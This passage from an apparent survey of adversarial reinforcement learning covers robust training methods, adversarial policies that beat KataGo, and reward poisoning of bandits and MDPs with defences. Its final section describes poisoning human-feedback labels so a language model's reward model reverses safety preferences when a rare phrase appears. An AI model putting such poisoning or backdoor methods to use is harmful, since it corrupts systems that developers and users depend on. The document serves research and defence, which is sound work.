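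To find a suitable start, they adjust a merely stabilising controller until its H-infinity norm falls below 1. Here the norm is the square root of the largest ratio of $\sum(x^2+u^2)$ to $5\sum w^2$. It is 2.28 for $K = 0.2$ and 0.87 for $K = 0.6$. After this adjustment, even single alternating steps converged in their example, though some other schedules still failed from robust starts.

The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, where nobody can confirm that the adversary has reached its best response. The failure doesn't carry over exactly to Pinto and colleagues' method, because they capped the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, and a capped force can push a stable linear system only a limited distance. But the failure still shows that alternating updates have no general guarantee of stability, even on an easy problem.

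### Learning to beat a single opponent

Training can also run smoothly and still produce a fragile agent. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there and may stumble when the wind stops. Making the wind random at every step doesn't solve this, because the gusts roughly cancel out. The robot needs to prepare for a strong wind that lasts a whole episode and could come from either side, but a standard adversary network cannot represent this.

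Robustness via adversary populations (RAP) trains several adversaries from different random starting weights and picks one at random for each episode. If the agent specialises against one adversary, another can exploit this by pushing in the opposite direction. The adversaries add their actions to the agent's, as in the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' method.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against both. This could mean that the three adversaries were weak, so the tests with altered physics are better evidence. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs and eight tests that changed the friction of different body parts.

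| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without an adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

The population of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. In other Hopper tests, which scaled friction and torso mass, an agent trained against one adversary scored slightly lower than plain PPO (1,094 against 1,182), while one trained against three scored 2,039. Pinto and colleagues had found a benefit from one adversary, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto's team chose the points of attack by hand.

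Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant but did worse than no defence on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah agent had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of the rest of the range, and a different friction range removed the problem. Using a population of adversaries avoids choosing such a range but still requires choosing the population's size. On Hopper, robustness stopped improving beyond three adversaries, possibly because a fixed number of training steps was split among more of them.

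Averaging over a whole population gives weak adversaries as much influence as strong ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) instead train the agent on its average return against the $k$ adversaries that lower its return most. Suppose five adversaries reduce an agent's return to 90, 80, 70, 40 and 10. RAP would train on the average of all five, 58, and a pure worst-case method on 10. With $k = 2$, herding trains on 25. Including the next-worst adversaries is also meant to reduce excessive caution, because the single worst one may represent a situation that would never occur. Only the $k$ worst adversaries learn in each round.

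Dong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for using many adversaries. They show that a sufficiently varied set of fixed adversaries comes within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case, and conclude that about $1/\epsilon$ adversaries are enough. But their theorem gives only a minimum size for such a set, so it doesn't establish that a small set suffices.

The experiments are more persuasive. Each agent was frozen after training, and new adversaries were then trained against it from ten random seeds. The table gives normalised returns.

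| Training | Hopper: undisturbed | New adversary | HalfCheetah: undisturbed | New adversary | Walker2d: undisturbed | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| RARL | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| RAP | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Herding | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Herding had the highest return against new adversaries on all three tasks. On Walker2d, RAP halved the undisturbed return and gained nothing under attack, so training against a population of adversaries can also hurt performance. When mass and friction changed, herding clearly beat the other methods on Hopper and HalfCheetah but was only competitive on Walker2d. Herding doesn't limit how hard each adversary can push, so if all $k$ of the worst adversaries make the task impossible, the agent still has nothing to learn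 from.

### Limiting the adversary's force

An agent can't learn to walk if the adversary always knocks it over immediately. Wu and colleagues plotted the states that a RARL agent visited while learning to run in a simulator. In many of them its body was low, tilted and almost motionless, which means that much of its experience came from falls. Adversarial training can also make an agent too cautious to attempt a task it is able to do.

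Early repairs penalised large disturbances, limited how fast a disturbance could change, or strengthened the adversary only as the agent improved. A fixed penalty needs a weight, and the right weight differs between tasks. Lee and Lee avoid choosing one by having the adversary maximise a ratio:

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\right]}$$

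where $c_t$ is the agent's cost at step $t$ and $w_t$ the disturbance. Doubling every push multiplies the denominator by four. If the original pushes caused a cost of 10, stronger ones pay off only if they raise the cost above 40. In training, their method, CoDRA, follows the gradient of the logarithm of this ratio. For the adversary's parameters $\phi$, this is

$$\frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}$$

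The agent still simply minimises its cost, so the ratio affects it only through the disturbances it meets.

CoDRA's gains were large on a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty. Under a constant sideways force of 4, its agent had an average cost of 2.63 and fell in 8% of episodes. RARL, the best alternative at that force, had a cost of 5.13, and all five other methods in the main comparison fell in at least 54% of episodes. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and its lead was small. Training with random forces helped less than CoDRA did. At a force of 2, it had a cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA.

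On a single pendulum, which is easier to control, CoDRA did worse than ordinary training. Its cost was 1.91 without a disturbance, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training, and 34.1 under a force of 6, compared with 28.8. RARL did not destabilise training there, so there was little to repair. Lee and Lee tested the agents with constant forces and did not train new adversaries against them after training, so CoDRA's worst case is unknown. The ratio resembles the H-infinity norm, but it measures the response to one learned adversary rather than to every disturbance, and provides no formal guarantee.

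### Keeping the task solvable

A disturbance that is harmless on open ground can be fatal on a narrow bridge. If the agent has to cross that bridge, an attack of the same strength everywhere may be too weak in most places and too strong in the one that matters. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the damage an attack may do in each state, so that its permitted strength varies. For a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an attack $\xi$ is allowed only if

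$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Each Q-value here is the return of the best policy under those conditions. If an agent could get a return of 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ the attack must still allow a return of at least 6.

The value of $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the agent is. In the earlier example, a narrow bridge is worth 10 normally and 0 in the worst case, and a wide one is worth 8 in both. If the attack uses its full allowance, the narrow bridge is worth $10\alpha$ and the wide one 8, so the agent takes the wide bridge when $\alpha$ is below 0.8. In a small grid world with deadly cells, an agent using ordinary robust planning was so pessimistic that it avoided the path to the goal, but with $\alpha = 0.3$ it reached the goal.

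For larger tasks, the method takes the direction of the attack from an existing gradient attack and chooses only its size. A neural network estimates the return for each of 40 candidate sizes, and the method sets the limit at the largest size that preserves enough return. It then draws a size at random, nearly always below the limit but occasionally above it, so that the network learns about attacks of many strengths. The optimal policies in the definition are unknown, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead.

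Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a SAC agent for HalfCheetah this way against false observations. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Agents trained on random sizes were robust across a wider range, but the reward-preserving agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more than either across most of the range, including when there was no attack. The experiments covered only one task, with three training runs per setting. They did not include changes to the dynamics or attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which had exposed weaknesses in other defences against false observations. The method addresses attacks that make learning impossible, but its effect on overfitting to one type of attack is still unclear.

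### Easing off when the agent is about to fall

RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses a simpler signal of danger. The designer lists measurements that indicate trouble, such as a low torso, and sets a threshold for each. The adversary's reward is

$$r_{adv} = -\left(r + R(s)\right), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s_i)$$

where $r$ is the agent's reward and $R_i$ measures how far reading $s_i$ has crossed its threshold. If the torso should stay above 1.0 and drops to 0.6, its term is 0.4. The adversary loses reward while the agent is in danger, so it has a reason not to push the agent over. Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse, strengthening attacks in dangerous states, and the agent learned much less.

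RACER's other component addresses instability in the value estimates. SAC trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, because a single Q-function tends to overestimate. Under attack, the two estimates can drift far apart. If they are 10 and 4, training uses 4, and repeated errors like this make the agent undervalue good actions. RACER adds a penalty proportional to $(q_0 - q_1)^2$, divided by the typical size of the estimates.

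The next table shows each finished agent's returns against a new adversary trained against it, with standard deviations over five runs. RACER builds on QARL, which starts with an adversary that acts partly at random and gradually makes it more rational.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
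| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the gaps are small relative to the variation between runs. Its results also vary with the weight of the disagreement penalty. In tests with altered physics on Walker-Run, the average return was 214 without the penalty, 264 with a weight of 0.0001 and 205 with 0.001. These differences could be mostly noise. The danger signal works only for failures that the designer anticipated, and the agent still trains against one adversary at a time, so it may overfit to that adversary.

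### Generating bad episodes without an opponent

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) replaces the adversary with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data through many small denoising steps. The model, called AD-RRL, learns to generate whole episodes by training on those the agent has played, while a second network learns to predict an episode's return. At each denoising step, AD-RRL adjusts the unfinished episode slightly to lower its predicted return. The agent then trains on the resulting low-return episodes, plays some real ones, and the cycle repeats.

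The size of the nudge comes from CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. CVaR equals the lowest average obtainable by reweighting the episodes so that no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$ and the weights average 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth of the episodes get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0. Foffano and colleagues derived a limit on the nudges that keeps the generated episodes within these constraints. Bad episodes must therefore remain reasonably likely under the learned model, which makes the agent less likely to prepare for impossible disasters.

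On unaltered physics, AD-RRL did not appear over-cautious. It scored 4,358 on Walker, while the same diffusion method without the nudges scored 3,489. On Hopper, AD-RRL scored 3,280 and the version without nudges scored 3,347. M2TD3, which trains for the worst physics within a set range, scored 362 on Hopper, compared with 2,999 for plain PPO. Either over-caution or poor tuning could explain M2TD3's low score.

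AD-RRL also kept more of its return than the other methods in most tests with altered mass, friction or gravity. Its performance fell under some extreme changes, probably because its diffusion model rarely generates episodes unlike those the agent has already played. AD-RRL doesn't train an opponent, so it avoids the instability of two learners competing, but the agent depends on the diffusion model's accuracy. Foffano and colleagues tested it only on changed physics, not against an adversary trained to defeat it.

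## Opponents trained to make an agent lose

The attackers described so far changed an agent's observations, pushed on its body or rearranged its surroundings. Many real attackers can do none of this, but they can act in the same world as the agent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data but can't change anyone else's orders. Other drivers can affect a self-driving car's camera image only by moving around. An adversarial policy takes ordinary actions in the shared world that lead the victim into situations it handles badly. Its victim has finished training, whereas the adversary in RARL helps to train the agent it faces.

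### Turning a game into an ordinary learning task

Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player Markov game in which the victim's policy $\pi_v$ no longer changes. They consider this realistic because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. As with the attacks on observations, a frozen victim leaves the attacker with an ordinary MDP. Its transition probabilities average over the victim's possible actions $b$:

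$$T_{adv}(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b|s)\, T(s'|s,a,b)$$

The adversary can therefore learn with a standard algorithm such as PPO. It needs many games against the victim, but no access to the victim's network or training. (Attackers who can tamper with training have another option, which is to plant a backdoor that an opponent's moves trigger.)

The adversary looks for the strategy that gains the most against the victim. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a frozen victim plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent that always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. Against a victim that plays each option a third of the time, no opponent gains anything on average. A victim's exploitability is the gain of the best possible opponent over the value of the game, here 0.1. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

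Game-playing agents usually learn by self-play, training against current or past copies of themselves. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, which gives some reason to expect agents trained this way to resist adversarial policies.

### Humanoids that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that another team had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps on four two-player games in a physics simulator. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty against another. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and received a reward only at the end of a game.

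In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, kneeling worked less well than normal play.

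To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives each opponent's win rate in You Shall Not Pass.

| Opponent | Victim sees the opponent | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 | 78 |
| Adversary | 86 | 1 |

Masking hurts the victim against a normal opponent, but against the adversary it turns a likely loss into an almost certain win. Masking would not have helped if the adversary had won by physically blocking the runner, so the adversary must have won through what the victim saw. This resembles an attack that alters observations, except that every observation here was genuine. The test doesn't show that a masked victim is safe, because this adversary had trained only against an unmasked one.

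Unfamiliar observations alone do not explain the adversary's success. The adversary produced very unusual activity inside the victim's network, but an opponent that moved at random produced activity nearly as unusual and won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. The attack did much worse in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo, which may be because the adversary controls fewer of the values the victim observes: 15 numbers for joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid. An ant's four legs may also make it harder to topple.

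Training the victim further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But the victim forgot how to play against normal opponents unless it kept playing them during this training, and even then it lost to them about ten percentage points more often than before. New adversaries trained against the retrained victims won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the extra training seems to have helped against confusing observations but not against physical obstruction.

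An adversary learns faster if it can read the victim's network. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simulated football. Adversaries that received the victim's internal activations at every step did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoids played below human level, so a lack of skill might explain their vulnerability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before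 a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary learned from its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak ones. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker must be able to run that network on any position but doesn't need its weights.

The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the first adversary lost every game. They trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits and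 no passing rule, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The second adversary exploits a blind spot about rings of stones. In Go, stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. In a typical game that the team's Go expert analysed, the attack went as follows:

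1. At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked certain to die.
2. KataGo surrounded this group, and its own stones joined up into a closed ring.
3. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from the outside.
4. At move 189, the capture of the ring became unavoidable, and KataGo's huge lead was lost.

Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position completely differently, so the ring shape itself seems to cause the error. KataGo's creator, David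 Wu, suggested that such programs have trouble judging these groups, which are very rare in normal play.

The adversary ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and a novice on Wang's team beat it. But people can copy its strategy. After studying its games, the team's expert won 14 of 15 games, without help from a computer, against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against several other top programs.

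### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against this defence and two defences of their own.

Their first defence alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, and the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If convolution caused the blind spot, this change should have removed it. The table shows how new adversaries did. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a percentage of the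 victim's.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins (%) | Compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 | 5 |
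| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

Only the gift attack uses a new idea. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and plans to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. The other attacks are variations on the ring. Humans find them about equally easy to defend against, but a victim that has learned to handle one can still lose to the next.

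The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits, although the final-round adversary remained effective. That victim was also a slightly weaker player, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo at the same number of visits. The 467% figure for the vision transformer overstates the difficulty of the attack because it includes all the compute used to train the original adversary, from which training started. The additional training used less compute than the victim's own training. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

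Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a better result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 existing games by the original adversary, and Tseng's results show that resistance to an old adversary is weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

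### Does a stronger agent resist better?

Skill and robustness don't reliably go together in Go, although they should be more likely to there than elsewhere because beating an opponent is the whole task. As Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer learned, it became both stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary. This doesn't prove that skill makes an agent more fragile, because the adversary had learned to beat a strong version of KataGo. An early version of KataGo was much less vulnerable to the finished adversary, probably because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, but it lost to a cruder attack that the adversary used earlier in its training.

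More search helps the victim avoid some losing moves. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries trained against deeper search set traps that take more moves to play out. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still missed the right move when given a billion visits. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical cure. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, however, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched agents were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, and attributes the large gap to search. That comparison used one run per defence.

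Another reply is that self-play offers too little variety. An agent that meets only copies of itself rarely sees a ring, so it has little reason to learn about one. Evidence from a fighting game partly supports this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which train agents against a collection of opponents. The resulting agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a new opponent trained with PPO eventually beat the best agent from each method more than half the time. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

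More varied training might still work if finding new attacks took less compute. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive method, MADRID, which searches for situations that a policy handles badly instead of training an opponent. Attackers can also aim at a narrower failure than losing. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), the opponent plays against a model that generates game moves, and picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

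### A corrupted member in a team

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees an agent at least the value of the game against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to collaborative tasks such as driving, where Gleave and colleagues note that even the optimal policy may be exploitable.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They earn 1 if they pass each other and lose 10 if they collide, and both have learned to step to their right. If an attacker takes over one robot and makes it step to its left, they collide. The attack succeeds because the other robot's policy was the best one for its usual partner. A robot that always waited outside the corridor would be safe but would never earn anything. In a larger team, the attacker can treat the other members as part of the environment and train the corrupted one to minimise the team's reward, as an adversary does against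 a single frozen victim.

Removing the corrupted member requires finding it first. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) studies how to detect an imposter in a group of agents that discuss chess moves in text. An evolutionary search develops the imposter's strategies, because tests need realistic, evolved attacks to reveal how brittle a detector is.

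## Corrupting an agent's training through rewards, simulators and hidden triggers

An attacker who can tamper with an agent's training can create new weaknesses, whereas an adversarial policy can exploit only those the agent already has. The attacker can sometimes decide exactly what the agent will learn. Opportunities to tamper are common because rewards often pass through several systems before they reach the learner, developers train agents on simulators that other people wrote, and many teams download finished policies from public repositories.

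### Making the wrong policy look best

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, formulated reward poisoning as a search for the smallest change that makes a chosen policy optimal. Let $r^0$ be the original rewards, $r$ the altered ones and $\pi^{\dagger}$ the policy that the attacker wants the victim to learn. The attacker solves

$$\min_{r} \; \|r - r^0\| \quad \text{such that} \quad Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a$$

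where $Q$ is the Q-function that the victim computes from the altered rewards. The margin $\varepsilon$ ensures that the target policy is the only best policy instead of one of several that tie.

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, a task with a single state whose actions are called "arms". If the first arm's average reward is 1 and the second's is 0.5, an attacker can make the second look better by 0.1 by subtracting 0.6 from the reward each time the learner pulls the first arm. The first arm's average reward then appears to be 0.4.

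Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* why the attacker needs to change the rewards so little in total. A learner's regret is the reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm. Good bandit algorithms keep regret proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds $n$, which means they try inferior arms less and less often. The poisoning makes the first arm look inferior, so the learner soon pulls it only rarely, and the attacker rarely has to alter a reward. If the learner pulls the first arm $20 \ln n$ times, it does so 184 times in 10,000 rounds and 276 times in a million. The attacker's changes to the rewards total about 110 over 10,000 rounds and 166 over a million, while the learner loses almost 500,000 in true reward over the million rounds.

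Raising the second arm's reward to 1.1 would also work, but the attacker would have to add 0.6 on nearly every round, or about 600,000 in total.

This attack assumes that the attacker knows each arm's true average reward. An attacker who guesses and subtracts only 0.4 leaves the first arm at 0.6, so the learner keeps pulling it and the attacker keeps lowering its rewards to no effect. Jun and colleagues therefore designed attacks that work from the rewards seen so far. Whenever the learner pulls any arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's, with an allowance for chance.

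They applied this to two widely used algorithms. The $\epsilon$-greedy algorithm usually pulls the arm with the best average and occasionally pulls one at random. The attack makes it choose the target arm in every round that isn't random, and random rounds become rarer over time. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as the learner pulls it more often. If the attacker keeps the other arms' averages below the target's by the allowance for chance plus a margin equal to the noise in the rewards, then with high probability UCB pulls each of them at most $2 + 9 \ln n$ times in $n$ rounds, or about 126 times in a million rounds.

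Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change in rewards needed to attack UCB over $n$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$ and proved that no attack can do much better. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, described an attacker who can't change the rewards but can swap the arm that the learner selected, so the learner credits the reward to the wrong arm. This attacker can also steer UCB to a target arm without knowing the arms' average rewards, and the number of swaps needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

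Companies use bandit algorithms to choose news articles and advertisements. Jun and colleagues note that large systems often record the choice and the reward separately and join the records later. An attacker with access to the joining step could see both and alter the reward. In a clinical trial that uses a bandit to assign treatments, the same attack could cause most patients to receive an inferior treatment.

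### Tasks with many states

With more than one state, an attacker also has to account for later rewards. Ma and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy is always to stay, which is worth 10 from either state, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent always to move, and wants moving to be worth at least 1 more than staying. The attack that changes the rewards least is to reverse them, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. Always moving is then worth 10, and staying once before moving is worth 9.

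The victim in their analysis learns from a fixed batch of records. It estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards, then computes the best policy for that estimated MDP. The attacker knows the records and the learning method. With finitely many states and actions, the attacker's problem is convex, so standard software finds the true minimum. Ma and colleagues also proved that an attacker can impose any target policy on this victim by altering rewards alone. That result does not extend to every kind of victim, since a controller that assumes a quadratic cost can learn only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

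Poisoning a batch requires a larger total change to the rewards than poisoning a bandit. In the two-state example, the attacker changes the reward in each of the four records by 1. If the batch held 1,000 copies of each record, the attacker would have to change the rewards by 4,000 in total to shift the averages by the same amount. Attacking a bandit requires less because the learner stops collecting data about an arm once the attacker has made it look bad.

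When an agent learns while it acts, an attacker can also respond to what it has learned so far. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this case with a limit on how much the attacker may change any single reward. If the limit is below one threshold, no attack can impose the target policy, and if it is above a second, higher threshold, an attack can. Under mild conditions, attacks that adapt to the agent's current Q-values need a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, while fixed attacks, which always change the same reward in the same way, can need exponentially many.

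The difference comes from exploration. In a corridor of 20 states, an untrained agent might step forward or return to the start with equal probability. It would then reach the far end on about one attempt in a million, so a fixed attack can rarely influence what it learns there. An adaptive attacker can first reward each step forward to lead the agent to the far end, teach it the target action there, and then work backwards through the earlier states.

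Attackers can also change which states the agent's actions lead to. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) treated altered rewards and altered transition probabilities in one framework, both for agents that plan in the poisoned environment and for agents that learn in it online. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) develops the same approach. Changing transitions is less flexible than changing rewards. In the two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 in both states, so an attacker can't make moving the better policy by changing where the actions lead. When some states are much better than others, though, an attacker can make a good action look bad by having it lead to a bad state.

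### Learning from rewards that may be false

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a defence for an agent that sees only the poisoned rewards and suspects an attack. The agent considers every original reward function that an attacker could have turned into the one it sees, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over that set.

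In the two-arm example from the start of this section, an attacker who minimises the sum of squared changes would lower the first arm's reward from 1 to 0.7 and raise the second's from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent sees a gap of exactly 0.1. If it knows that this is the attacker's margin, it can infer that the original rewards were $0.7 + t$ and $0.8 - t$ for some unknown $t \ge 0$. An agent that trusts the poisoned rewards pulls the second arm and earns 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin earns 0.75 on average whatever $t$ is, because the two original rewards always add up to 1.5, and no other policy guarantees as much. If there was no attack, the coin toss earns only 0.05 less per round than pulling the second arm.

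The defence depends on the attacker making the smallest change that works. An agent that observes a gap of 0.3 and assumes a margin of 0.1 would treat the rewards as genuine, because the attacker would have stopped at 0.1. Banihashem and colleagues also cover the case where the margin is unknown, but the agent must then assume one at least as large as the attacker's.

Another approach is to design learners whose losses grow gradually with the amount of corruption. Liu and Lai's robust bandit algorithm takes an upper limit $A$ on the attacker's total spending and keeps regret within

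$$O\left(\max\{\log n, A\}\right)$$

An attacker who changes the rewards by a total of order $\log n$ can make ordinary UCB lose reward in almost every round. Against the robust algorithm, an attacker who changes them by a total of 1,000 can cause regret only of the order of 1,000 over a million rounds. The guarantee no longer applies if the total change exceeds $A$.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that poisoning works even against bandit algorithms that make no assumptions about where rewards come from and perform well when an opponent chooses them. Their guarantees compare the learner with the best single arm according to the rewards it received, and after the poisoning that arm is the attacker's target. The attack therefore makes any algorithm with such a guarantee choose the target in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, and the average change it makes to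 the rewards per round also shrinks towards zero. A robust learner can force the attacker to make larger changes by testing every arm for longer, but it also loses reward during the extra tests.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) gives an algorithm for full MDPs whose regret over $n$ episodes is at most of the order of $\sqrt{n} + C$, up to logarithmic factors. $C$ is the total corruption of rewards and transitions, which the algorithm doesn't need as an input. Such guarantees usually count changes to every available action, including those the agent doesn't take. By that measure, the first attack in this section has a corruption of 0.6 in every round, or 600,000 in a million rounds, although the changes the attacker actually makes total only 166. The bound is then larger than the learner's actual loss and offers no protection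 against an attacker who sees the agent's choice before altering the reward.

### Poisoned human feedback

When developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward itself comes from people, and some of them may be hostile. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ such that the probability of preferring the first answer is

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

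The language model then learns, often through PPO, to write answers with high scores.

If 90% of people prefer a safe answer to a harmful one, the safe answer scores higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An attacker would need to supply about 44% of the labels to reverse that preference everywhere, but far fewer to reverse it only when a rare phrase appears. Among 100,000 comparisons, 500 poisoned ones are just 0.5% of the data, but they may be the only ones that contain the phrase.

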